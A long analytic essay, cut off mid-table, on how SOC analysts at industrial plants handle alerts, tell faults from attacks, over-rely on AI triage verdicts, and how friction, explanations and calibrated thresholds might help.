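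Dismissing alerts quickly isn't necessarily bias, though. A $50 phone call about an average alert is worthwhile only if it could prevent a loss of more than about $190,000. Calling about every alert would cost roughly $180,000 a year, which only some plants could justify. Alerts also vary widely around that average. New logic written to a PLC at night is rarer and more dangerous than most of what a detector flags, so the analyst should compare it with earlier night-time program changes, though the plant may have had only a handful.

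The example also assumes that the whole attack fits in one window. An attack that filled 100 windows would produce about 95 true alerts, or one in every 39 alerts. These would arrive close together, which is itself a clue, but a single program upload produces no such cluster.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as in laboratory searches for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. They tend to stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target. Bono's analysts had a much easier task in this respect, because one in every five emails they saw was an attack. Searching a picture is different from judging an alert, so the size of the effect in a SOC is unknown, but even a moderate one would matter. If analysts recognised seven out of ten true alerts, the 95% detection rate would fall to about 67% for the software and the analysts together.

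### How many false alarms can a control room afford?

ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard on alarm management, and EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, give benchmarks for how many process alarms one operator can handle. About one every ten minutes, or 150 a day, is acceptable, and about two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood.

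These limits don't transfer directly to security alerts. A process alarm should require a known action, such as opening a valve, and the operator may deal with it in a minute. A security alert has to be diagnosed, and if each one takes an hour of reading logs and phoning people, one analyst can't get through ten in a working day, even though a process operator handles 150 alarms.

Too many alarms can be more dangerous than too few. *When Alarms Stop Warning and Start Failing*, a column in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, blames excessive alarms for numerous multi-million-dollar incidents and says that none of the alarm-related events its author has examined was caused by a missing alarm. This is one person's experience with process alarms, and the column gives no counts. It also quotes an operator who could not say why he would need a certain alarm but felt better having it. A company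 might keep an oversensitive attack detector for a similar reason.

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) starts from the number of false alarms a control room could have the staff to handle. A detector that judges the process every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and 1% produces about 29. Blakely, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, set his limit on false alarms before seeing any results, then measured how much 11 detectors caught within it.

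He ran them on a simulated chemical process and on a real test facility that moves heat with sodium and has 143 data channels. He added artificial disturbances to recordings of normal operation from both, each disturbance meant to represent a kind of attack. The table shows the share of disturbed measurements that the best detector in each family flagged at a budget of 0.1%. The classical detectors use established statistical methods and machine learning simpler than neural networks.

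| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real facility | Neural, simulator | Neural, real facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small setpoint changes that resemble an operator's | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Artificial oscillation in a flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
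| Old readings replayed in place of live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the real facility, the neural detectors never exceeded 12% on any of the nine disturbances. The classical detectors scored 100% on seven of the nine, but their result for the flow oscillation fell sharply. A plant that bought a detector for its performance on a simulator could therefore find that it performs worse in operation, and the simulator results would not show for which attacks. Ndichu and colleagues similarly find that, in alert-screening research generally, algorithms have advanced faster than tests in real operations.

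The table probably overstates the detectors' performance somewhat. It uses the best member of each family for each disturbance, which a plant could not pick in advance, and the classical family had four members while the other had two. The simulated attackers also did not adapt to the detectors. However, a detector that flags 6% of the measurements may catch more than 6% of attacks, since a single flag may be enough to start an investigation. The simulator and the facility also run different processes, so the drop may come from that difference rather than from the use of simulation. The facility was in steady operation in 96.4% of the labelled stretches of its record. Blakely expects the neural detectors to do relatively better during start-ups and shutdowns, which the record does not contain.

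He also tested a simple limit alarm of the kind an operator might have, which sounds when a sensor leaves its permitted range. It raised no false alarms, but its median detection rate was zero at the three milder levels of severity and 11% at the most severe. A quiet alarm panel is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. One of the 11 detectors scored a sensor frozen at a false value as less anomalous than a healthy one, because a frozen sensor's readings have no noise.

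### Telling a fault from an attack

An analyst who takes an alert seriously still has to find out what caused it. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou, 2020) shows readings from two pressure sensors in a water-distribution test facility, one recorded during a simulated attack that leaks water and the other during a fault with a similar effect. A statistical detector cannot distinguish between them. Most detectors measure how far the process has moved from normal, and a leak lowers the pressure whether an attack or a fault caused it.

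Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 19 people, including researchers at test facilities, ICS security experts, and engineers at steel and water plants. Eighteen either had no measure for telling an attack from a fault or knew of no algorithm that came close to doing so reliably. Ahmed and colleagues don't report how many of the 19 worked in plants, and they describe their paper as opinion, so the figure is better evidence about the available technology than about everyday practice.

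Plants respond differently to faults and attacks. The interviewees from industry described maintenance routines that have matured over decades. The process usually keeps running while a dedicated team looks into the deviation, and for serious faults the team fits spare parts or switches to a backup line. A suspected attack may lead to a shutdown lasting hours, so mistaking a fault for an attack can stop production unnecessarily. Because faults are frequent, a fault is the sensible first guess, but an attack mistaken for one goes into a queue of routine repairs, where nobody is looking for an intruder.

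To help tell attacks from faults, Ahmed and colleagues suggest combining process data with network data, because a falsified reading may leave traces in the traffic even when the pressure curve looks like a leak. They also point out that if the motorised valve at a tank's inlet fails, the flow sensor behind it changes too, but a broken flow sensor doesn't move the valve. An attacker who wants a false flow reading to look consistent therefore has to manipulate both. They also hypothesise that faults are abrupt and random while attacks last longer, though a patient attacker could imitate a fault.

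In the 02:10 case, these methods would help only later, if at all, once the new logic disturbs the process. When the pump does fail, someone will have to connect the maintenance team's broken pump to the analyst's closed ticket, marked "benign", to catch the error.

### Four incidents and their first explanations

The clearest documented case of an attack mistaken for a fault happened at the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia in 2017. The malware, known as Triton or Trisis, targeted the safety controllers, which shut down equipment when conditions become dangerous. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the events from public sources. In June the attackers accidentally tripped one safety controller and halted the refinery. Engineers blamed the shutdown on a mechanical fault, and operations resumed after a week. (The report attributes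 this diagnosis to the refinery's engineers in one passage and to engineers from Schneider Electric, the controllers' manufacturer, in another.) The attackers kept their access for two more months. On 4 August, six controllers shut the refinery down again, and it lost about $938,000 in revenue.

Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the August shutdown, criticised the June inquiry at the 2019 S4 conference, saying it had covered the mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019). The June shutdown happened on a weekend evening, with a skeleton crew on site. E&E News, an energy news service, reports that after the August shutdown, engineers searched more widely and found unusual communications from the IT network to the plant's workstations.

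This looks like confirmation bias, because the June team looked only for evidence of the kind of cause it expected. It could also have been an ordinary judgement about what was likely, made by people without security training who wanted to restart a refinery. Showing bias would require evidence that the team had signs of an intrusion and discounted them, and neither CyberScoop nor Idaho National Laboratory reports that.

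The laboratory lists 41 observable signs from before the August shutdown and considers 14 of them relatively easy to notice. It estimates that the refinery could have understood the attack in less than 10 days if it had identified them earlier. But the laboratory's analysts knew which events belonged to the attack. Their list leaves out similar but harmless events at the refinery in the same period, so it cannot show how much the signs would have stood out at the time.

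The sources on Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, describe unexplained problems but don't establish that anyone mistook the attack for a fault, although it is often cited as another example of that error. Zetter, in *Countdown to Zero Day*, describes malware that had already been sabotaging centrifuges in secret, and computer trouble that went unexplained until researchers found malicious files. The people looking at the trouble may have kept an open mind about its cause. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010) judges that if Stuxnet was meant to destroy a limited number of centrifuges while staying hard to detect, it may have succeeded for a while. A small number of extra breakdowns would suit that purpose.

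The opposite mistake, seeing an attack where there was none, also occurs. In 2011 a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that hackers had logged in to a water utility from Russia and destroyed a pump. Federal investigators found no evidence of an intrusion, and the login came from a contractor travelling in Russia. Together, the strange login and the broken pump looked like an attack, although each had an innocent explanation. An analyst at 02:10 who had just read about Triton might make the same connection. Oldsmar in 2021 seems to be another example, since the suspected attack there now appears to have been human error.

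The public accounts of these four incidents mention no AI verdict, so none of them is evidence of bias induced by AI. But they show that a first explanation can persist for weeks in a plant when nobody tests the alternative. An AI tool could suggest the neglected alternative, or reinforce the first guess and give everyone another reason to stop looking. The list is also biased because it can include only errors that somebody later discovered.

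### What plant staff report about alarms and AI

For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners who work on protecting ICS. The practitioners' tasks included raising alarms when something looked abnormal, coordinating the operators' response, and analysing data to improve the alarm rules. They often struggled with tasks beyond detection, especially diagnosis. Fung and colleagues therefore propose AI tools that help people find the cause of an alarm.

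An AI tool would probably help operators most in diagnosing the cause of a problem, but wrong advice would also be hardest to notice there. An operator can confirm that the pressure is abnormal by looking at the gauge, but checking whether a worn seal is the cause may take hours. An operator who could easily check the cause would have less need for the tool.

Fung and colleagues report that AI-based detection is still uncommon in these plants. The barriers they found include limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology, and their earlier poster on the interviews adds regulatory requirements. They recommend interactive pilot projects, in which staff can see how a model behaves before they depend on it. Low trust in a vendor differs from algorithm aversion, because a practitioner may have good reasons to doubt a sales claim without ever having seen the algorithm make a mistake.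 Blakely's results would support some of those doubts.

*How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), an interview study of industrial companies, did find distrust after mistakes. Three participants received an email whenever software detected a possible anomaly, and false positives led them to ignore the emails. These anomalies were operating problems of all kinds, not specifically attacks. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) goes further, claiming that plant operators and maintenance technicians will switch a system off the first time it produces false output they can't explain. The paper offers no data for this sweeping claim. If it were even partly true, over-reliance would be a problem only in plants where the tool was still in use after its first months.

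*Frontline responders* (Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Cardiff University, surveyed 52 ICS security professionals in two groups. In the group of 20 that answered questions about human factors, 60% considered human analysts better than automated systems at detecting anomalies, and 95% wanted a human involved in detecting signs of intrusion. Participants also described alert fatigue, in which constant alerts make people less responsive and may lead them to overlook an important one. Other obstacles included poor security logs in ICS equipment and weak communication between security and manufacturing teams, both of which would make it harder to check an AI system's verdict overnight.

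Asiri and colleagues asked for opinions and did not observe anyone at work, so the 60% may reflect professional pride as much as performance. It also represents only 12 of 20 people. The survey does establish that experienced people regard alert overload as a real problem in OT. This is useful because, as Gnanasekaran and colleagues note, research on SOCs has mostly examined alert fatigue and false positives in traditional IT centres. For example, *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and confirmed high rates of false positives.

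The other group in the Cardiff study, 32 people, chose the signs that would reveal four kinds of attack. For an attack like Stuxnet, 28 chose unusual outgoing traffic and 25 chose changes to control logic. For an attack like those on Ukraine's power grid, 28 chose unusual use of remote-access connections. The useful signs depend heavily on the attack a person has in mind. An analyst who expects the last famous attack will look for its signs, which is close to what Carignan means by confirmation bias. However, participants chose from a list, so the survey shows which signs they recognise, not which they would think of unprompted.

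### How attackers can exploit these habits

Almost every valid engineer login comes from an engineer, and this base rate helps intruders who "live off the land" by using the plant's own accounts and tools. Analysts tend to assume that a login with stolen credentials is legitimate too. Before the first shutdown at Petro Rabigh, the attackers used an administrator's stolen login to reach an engineering workstation remotely, according to Idaho National Laboratory. An AI tool trained on the plant's normal activity may also classify such a login as benign, which would match what the analyst already expects.

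An attacker who can repeatedly trigger false alarms may exploit alert fatigue, teaching users to ignore a detector before the real attack begins. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University warns in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* that manipulated data can produce false alarms that desensitise operators. Manipulated data can also hide an attack from an anomaly detector altogether. CSET expects machine learning to improve the work of capable attackers but not that of less sophisticated ones.

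Analysts naturally respond to a noisy alert by raising its threshold or silencing it, which may be what the attacker wants. If they keep it active, each false alarm makes the next alert less believable. An analyst who grows sceptical under these conditions is learning correctly from the evidence she has seen, but she has no way of knowing that the attacker chose it.

### Have researchers tested OT staff with wrong AI advice?

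No published experiment appears to have measured how often OT analysts or control-room operators follow wrong security advice from an AI, so the figures for over-reliance come from studies of email analysts, students, cadets and doctors. Researchers have used simulated control rooms to test alarm displays and ways of presenting procedures, so the equipment for such an experiment exists.

Finding participants for studies may also be harder in a plant. Asiri and colleagues first asked 10 experts for interviews or focus groups, and all refused, citing company privacy policies, fear of revealing weaknesses and data-protection law. When the study used an anonymous online survey instead, 44 of the 76 people invited to the first round still declined. A plant operator might be even less willing to let outsiders record its staff making mistakes.

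Because attacks are rare, a realistic test also takes a long time. If one alert in 3,800 is real, an analyst who spends a minute on each would need more than 60 hours to see one attack. Fifty analysts working that long would give researchers only about 50 chances to observe whether someone misses a real attack. Researchers can shorten the test by including more attacks, as Bono did, but participants who see an attack every few minutes are likely to stay more alert than night-shift workers who have never seen one.

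## Does friction make people check the AI, and what does it cost?

Friction is meant to narrow the gap in effort between accepting an AI's verdict and checking it. In experiments outside security, it has helped people catch some of an AI's mistakes but has not reliably made them more accurate overall.

### Five forms of friction

A designer can add friction before the analyst sees the verdict or before she acts on it. There are five main forms:

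- Deciding first: the analyst records her own judgement before the software reveals the verdict. She has to look at the evidence, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again.
- A forced wait: the software holds the verdict back for a fixed time, in the hope that she forms a view of her own meanwhile.
- Verdict on request: she sees the verdict only if she clicks for it, since people may pay more attention to advice they asked for.
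- An independent check: the ticket stays open until she has consulted a source the AI did not use, such as the operator.
- A second person's approval: someone else has to agree before she closes the ticket or isolates equipment.

The first three may make the analyst think harder, but they give her no new information. At 02:10 she would still have only a valid login and an upload command, and she could easily settle on "maintenance" without the AI's help. A call to the control room could reveal that nobody is working on the pump. But the source has to be independent. If the tool based "matches maintenance pattern" on the maintenance calendar, rereading that calendar adds very little.

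A second approver is most useful when that person knows something the first doesn't, as a control engineer would. Two analysts looking at the same screen can make the same mistake, and each may assume the other has checked.

### An experiment with meals

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt doctors' snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether similar interruptions, known as cognitive forcing functions, reduce over-reliance on AI. They showed online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, picking each from a list of about 10.

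A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it suggested the ingredient with the next most carbohydrates. Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one version of this design added a note when the AI's confidence was low. Three other designs added friction. Participants either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds with a message on screen that the AI was processing the image, or clicked a button if they wanted the suggestion. The analysis covers 199 people, who each tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each.

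| Design | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% (same questions, no advice) | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion and explanation with friction | 57% | 27% | 48% |

In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, wrong AI advice lowered the share of right answers from 49% to 8%, and friction recovered a little under half of that loss. Even with friction, people followed the wrong advice almost half the time. Results did not differ significantly between the three friction designs, so there is little reason from this experiment to prefer one over another.

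Friction did not significantly improve results over all the questions. The averages imply that people with friction found the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion at once. They therefore gained 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lost about five when it was right. If q is the share of the AI's verdicts that are wrong, the number of extra errors on correct verdicts for each wrong verdict caught is

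5 × (1 − q) / (19 × q).

For the 94% shown at 02:10, q is 6%, which gives about four unnecessary phone calls for each attack caught. That many calls would be worth making. If the tool calls every alert benign and only one alert in 3,800 is real, the figure rises to about 1,000. These figures are rough, because the five-point loss is a small difference between uncertain averages and the task had nothing to do with security. They still suggest using friction only where a verdict has a real chance of being wrong and a missed attack would do serious harm.

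Participants rated the friction designs as more complex than the simpler AI designs, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. When the AI's advice was wrong, they also tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This fits with how people generally avoid mental effort. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University found a dislike of mental effort across more than 100 studies of demanding tasks.

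Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys demanding mental work, and concluded that people who scored high on it benefited most from friction. They based this on a strict measure that required both finding the right ingredient and choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, friction raised high scorers' success on this measure from 2% to 11%, while low scorers' rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. On finding the right ingredient alone, high and low scorers improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. That task is closer to noticing that an AI verdict is wrong, so the difference between the groups may matter less in a SOC. Friction also lowered high scorers' willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while low scorers' ratings did not change significantly.

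### Later tests give mixed results

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a different form of friction, in which people had to answer questions before accepting an AI's work. The 214 online participants reviewed plans and drafts that an AI had produced for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the AI's plan. Another chose the plan's most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth received no questions.

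The group given assumption questions relied least on the faulty plans, and the "what if" group relied on them most. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in over-reliance, so neither differed significantly from the group without questions. The abstract's claim that assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than the main comparison supports.

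A further analysis, adjusted for differences between participants, seems to show that the assumption questions made people less accurate. But it also shows the tasks with planted errors as easier, when in the raw results they were harder, so the paper may have reversed right and wrong answers in this analysis. If so, the adjusted result would favour the assumption questions over no friction.

An assumption question might suit the 02:10 alert. The verdict "benign" rests on the assumption that the engineer himself used his account to write the new logic. An analyst who has to name that assumption may think to call the engineer. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall mental workload between the groups, but their participants reviewed only five tasks, and an analyst may face dozens of alerts in a night.

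*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises an experiment with 373 people in which three forms of friction did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What*, a paper on the roles of language models in decisions, cites research in which forcing people to think made automation bias worse. A milder form of friction gives people only part of the AI's reasoning and leaves them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced over-reliance in two studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected short texts.

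No experiment seems to have tested friction on security analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have examined even the broader question of how displaying an AI's confidence affects decisions to escalate an alert. If friction recovered the same share of the loss among Bono's email analysts as it did with the meals, they would miss about 33% of the attacks wrongly labelled "benign", instead of 46%. The group without AI missed 17%. This estimate is only a guess, and the psychiatric experiment suggests there could be no benefit.

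### When correcting the AI takes more work than accepting it

Requiring an extra step for only one choice makes the other more attractive. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw 10 tables, each with a figure to judge as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, and some were wrong. To reject a figure, half the workers only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right value.

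The people who had to enter a value made fewer corrections and accepted more of the AI's errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, perhaps because looking for a better value showed them that the AI had been right. Overall, they were slightly more accurate (68% against 66%), though this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The experiment doesn't show that the extra work made people worse at the task as a whole, although Beck and colleagues stress the missed errors in their abstract.

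A plant could still be less safe at equal accuracy, because a missed attack can do far more harm than an unnecessary phone call. Suppose the SOC's software lets the analyst accept "benign" with a click but requires her to justify an override in writing. That requirement could well discourage her from raising the doubts managers most want to hear about, even if they see it as a safeguard against careless decisions. The size of the effect may differ here, because justifying a decision is different from typing a number from a table.

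Friction can also push analysts to escalate too much. If closing an alert requires a work-order number and escalating it takes one click, a tired analyst may escalate everything and leave the plant's engineers to sort through the alerts. For most alerts, a sensible starting point is to require the same amount of work whether the analyst agrees or disagrees with the AI. For a few dangerous changes, the plant may deliberately make "benign" the harder verdict to accept.

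Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI is right and another correct the errors. In a SOC, the first analyst could flag a doubtful verdict with a click and pass the alert to a colleague with time to investigate. Questioning the AI would take her almost no effort. The colleague's queue could grow quickly, though, and a small plant may have only one analyst on duty at night.

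The experiment also shows how much checking depends on knowledge. Participants corrected 82% of the figures with a spelling or digit error and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules. Making people look longer would probably do little to help someone who doesn't understand the rules, or an analyst who has to check the pump's new program but can't read ladder logic.

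Whether the AI got the first three tables all right or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how participants in the experiment treated the next seven. This is evidence against the early "lock-in" that Malamas and Koutras describe, although 10 tables may be too few for a habit to form. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect either. The researchers had also measured attitudes to AI in a subset of participants a week earlier. The more sceptical people in this subset caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

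### "Look here" or "do this"?

Software can also draw attention to an event without recommending anything. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this kind of help with direct recommendations in chess. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 players with official master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at critical moments. In others, it marked such moments as important but suggested no move. In the remaining games, they had no help.

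Showing players the best move helped most at that moment, but on the moves that followed they made more mistakes, took longer to decide and had trouble regaining their rhythm. When the AI only marked the moment, the immediate improvement was smaller, but players thought more carefully and played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the marker alone, while weaker players gained less from it.

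At 02:10, a "look here" message might read, "The logic of this pump's controller changed outside scheduled hours." The analyst would have no "benign" verdict to rely on, and she might be better prepared for the next alert in the same attack. This kind of message could also help her more with a suspicious login, where she is the expert, than with ladder logic, where her skill is closer to that of the weaker chess players.

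The comparison with chess has two important limits. The AI's moves were highly accurate, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong. The marked positions were also critical, whereas nearly all of a plant's security alerts are harmless. If the software marks 200 alerts a day and all of them are harmless, analysts will probably stop checking them. A marker also can't help with an attack that the detector misses.

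### What about delays, habits and workarounds?

Friction takes time, and an attacker may be at work while the analyst fills in a form. The PLC can start running the new logic within milliseconds, so a check cannot prevent the change, only shorten the time it stays in place. Some attacks leave enough time for a check. The intruders at Petro Rabigh kept their access for two months after the first shutdown, so an eight-minute phone call would hardly have slowed the response. Other attacks could cause damage in minutes. Poulidis and colleagues accept that recommendations are better when speed matters more than reflection, as when a pilot has to avoid a collision.

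The delay matters less if the extra steps apply to closing an alert but not to asking for help. An analyst should be able to call the control room at any time without entering a justification in the software. Isolating a PLC, however, can itself create a hazard, so a quick call to the operator first is usually worth the delay. The plant should decide in advance what the analyst may do if nobody answers.

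Habituation is harder to deal with. A question that makes someone think at first may get an automatic click within days, especially if the answer has always been the same. The experiments with meals and writing tasks were too short to show this. *Who Does What* mentions alert fatigue among physicians when discussing forcing that backfires. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which doctors accepted fewer of a system's recommendations when they had to evaluate many of them.

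The simplest protection is to ask rarely. Asking for a fact instead of a confirmation also helps, because "Who is working on the pump?" is harder to answer without thinking than "Is this change planned?" Planted test alerts could show whether people still read the question.

Friction may also make experienced analysts trust the AI too little. *ContextBuddy* (2025), which describes a tool for investigating intrusion alerts, warns that delaying recommendations may do this to experts who already distrust AI, though it bases the warning on earlier research and did not test it. Asking analysts to record their own answer before they see the AI's carries a similar risk, because they may want to defend what they wrote. A "don't know" option would let them record their doubts without committing to a verdict before the software shows the AI's view.

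Busy people also find ways around extra steps. Someone who has to enter a work-order number may type "n/a" or reuse yesterday's number, and a colleague may approve 10 tickets at once without opening them. The software could accept only a work order that covers this pump tonight, but an emergency repair may not have one yet. The form therefore needs a "no work order" option that leads to a phone call, or honest staff will learn to invent numbers. Even a valid number doesn't prove that the request is genuine, because an intruder with an engineer's account might be able to create the work order too.

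### A design for the 02:10 alert

Slowing people down only when the AI is unsure would save a lot of time. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes an experiment that set people's decision time by the AI's confidence, and Buçinca and colleagues also suggest taking the AI's uncertainty into account. But at 02:10 the AI reports 94% confidence, so such a rule could let the alert through with little or no delay. A rule based on the AI's severity rating would have the same flaw.

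A plant could instead choose the check based on how the event could affect the process. The following illustrative design assumes a SOC that monitors several plants and receives 200 alerts a day. Every number in the table is invented.

| What the alert concerns | Step before closing it | Alerts a day | Extra analyst time per alert | Extra analyst time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that can change the process, such as a failed login to a reporting server | None | 170 | 0 | 0 |
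| Access that could lead to a change, such as a remote session on an engineering workstation | Record a judgement before seeing the verdict | 25 | 1 minute | 25 minutes |
| A change to equipment that could injure someone or stop production if it failed | Record a judgement, then telephone the control room | 5 | 8 minutes | 40 minutes |
| A change from the row above that the control room cannot explain | A control engineer compares the logic and approves the closure | 1 every two days | 20 more minutes | 10 minutes |

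The total is 75 analyst-minutes a day. Requiring the eight-minute call for all 200 alerts would take almost 27 hours, or more than three full-time shifts. Even a 30-second wait on every alert would take 100 minutes, without giving the analysts any new information. They might also use the wait to start on another alert, which would save time but defeat the purpose of the wait.

If the pump is important enough, the 02:10 alert belongs in the third row whatever the AI's verdict. The software first shows the analyst the account, the workstation, the PLC and the time, and asks whether she thinks the change was planned. She chooses "don't know", then calls the control room on a number from the plant's own directory and asks who is working on the pump and what they are changing. If the operator names a contractor who is standing next to the pump, the analyst records the name and closes the alert.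 If nobody knows of any work, she wakes the control engineer, who compares the new logic with the last approved copy.

The software can show the AI's verdict after the analyst has answered the first question, or leave it out for this small group of alerts. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* argues that an AI that sometimes withholds its advice spares people from repeatedly deciding whether to trust it. The analyst would lose little without a verdict on a changed pump program, because she has to call the plant anyway.

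Five calls a day cost about $91,000 a year at the $50 per call used earlier. They pay for themselves if they prevent one loss of that size each year, or one of about $910,000 every 10 years. A plant whose worst case is a damaged pump might reasonably make fewer calls, while one that handles toxic chemicals might make more.

AI could also reduce the effort each check takes. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a university SOC where an AI companion gathered evidence from several systems and drafted reports, while analysts chose whether to use it and made the final decisions. The study did not test friction, but a similar tool could find the work order and the operator's telephone number before the analyst asks for them. She should still judge what she learns from the call herself, because a summary from the same AI would not be an independent check.

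The design would be hardest to carry out during an annual overhaul. If contractors changed 100 controllers in a day, the calls alone would take more than 13 hours. The plant could give the SOC a list of planned changes each morning, naming the equipment and people involved, so that analysts need to call only about changes that aren't listed. An intruder's change might still pass for a listed one, so the control engineer would have to compare the finished programs with the approved ones before the plant restarts.

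## Do explanations and confidence scores correct an analyst's trust?

Designers add explanations and confidence scores to make a verdict easier to check, whereas friction makes the analyst work harder before she accepts it. Some explanations do seem to make checking easier, but others mainly make the verdict more convincing. Explanations for industrial detectors also often point to the wrong component.

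### What the software can show

At 02:10 the software could show more than "benign, 94%". It could list the inputs that drove the score, such as the account, the hour and the type of command. SHAP, a common method, estimates how much each input raised or lowered a model's score. If the software monitors the physical process, it could list the sensors with the most unusual readings. It could also show similar past events and their outcomes, a probability, or a short written rationale.

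Another option is a counterfactual, which describes a change in the facts that would have changed the verdict. For example, it might read, "Without this week's maintenance entry, this alert would be rated suspicious." Ndichu and colleagues consider counterfactuals particularly suitable for SOCs because they suggest what to investigate next. Here the analyst would check whether the maintenance entry covers this pump.

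All of these describe how the software reached its verdict, which can rest on a bad inference even when the description is accurate.

### Why a "benign" alert can still need a phone call

A probability can be compared directly with the costs of acting. Let p be the chance that an alert is an attack, C_false the cost of investigating a harmless alert, and C_miss the cost of closing a real attack. On average, closing the alert costs p × C_miss and investigating it costs (1 − p) × C_false. The two are equal at

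p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss),

and the analyst should investigate when p is higher than p*. (This matches the earlier comparison of loss and response cost if C_miss is the loss minus the cost of responding.)

If investigating a false alarm costs 1 unit and missing an attack costs 50, p* is 1/51, or about 2%. The 02:10 alert has a 6% chance of being an attack, so the analyst should investigate it even though it is labelled "benign". Closing 100 alerts like this one without investigation would cost an average of 300 units (6 missed attacks × 50), while investigating them all would cost an average of 94 (94 false alarms × 1).

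The label is misleading because it shows only which explanation is more likely. This implies a 50% threshold for acting, which would be right if a missed attack and a false alarm were equally harmful. A label reading "6% chance of attack, call the plant above 2%" would give the same estimate but lead to the opposite decision. A shutdown is more disruptive than a call, so it needs a higher threshold.

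### Can anyone check the 6%?

The formula works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 6% of the alerts given a 6% chance of being attacks turn out to be attacks. A tool can rank alerts correctly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if a third of the alerts it scores at 6% are attacks. Engineers can often correct this by fitting a curve that converts scores into the attack rates observed in past alerts. However, they need examples of attacks, and *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) describes labelled attack data for industrial control systems as extremely scarce and quickly outdated.

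The invented detector from earlier raises about 3,650 alerts a year and catches roughly one real attack. If its scores are calibrated, at most about 16 alerts a year can score 6%. Even if all 16 turn out to be harmless, the plant learns very little, because a true rate of 6% would produce that result more than a third of the time. Rejecting 6% at the 5% significance level would take 49 harmless alerts in a row, or about three years. Showing that the true rate is below the 2% threshold would take 149, or more than nine years. By then the plant will probably have replaced some of its equipment, and the vendor will probably have replaced its model.

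A vendor can calibrate the tool on test data with plenty of attacks, but that calibration may not hold in a plant where attacks are much rarer. Suppose half of the test alerts were attacks. If only one alert in 3,800 is real in the plant, the same evidence that scored 6% in the test would mean about a one in 60,000 chance of an attack, and even a phone call would rarely be worthwhile. The analyst can't tell from the screen whether the 94% was calibrated on data with many attacks or on data like her plant's. Until the vendor can show her, it seems safer to decide by what could happen if the pump failed than by small differences in the score.

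### A simulation without analysts

In January 2026, Chowdhury and Tanvir of Ontario Tech University applied the threshold formula to a SOC in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. They used a public dataset of labelled network traffic and two detection models, logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a random forest (which combines many decision trees). They assumed that a missed attack is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 9.1%.

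The paper compares three displays, but its analysts are simulated, and only in the sense that a fixed rule takes their place.

| Display | Rule in place of the analyst | Missed attacks / false alarms, logistic regression | Missed attacks / false alarms, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | Escalate at 50% or more | 23,693 / 12,959 | 27,400 / 12,034 |
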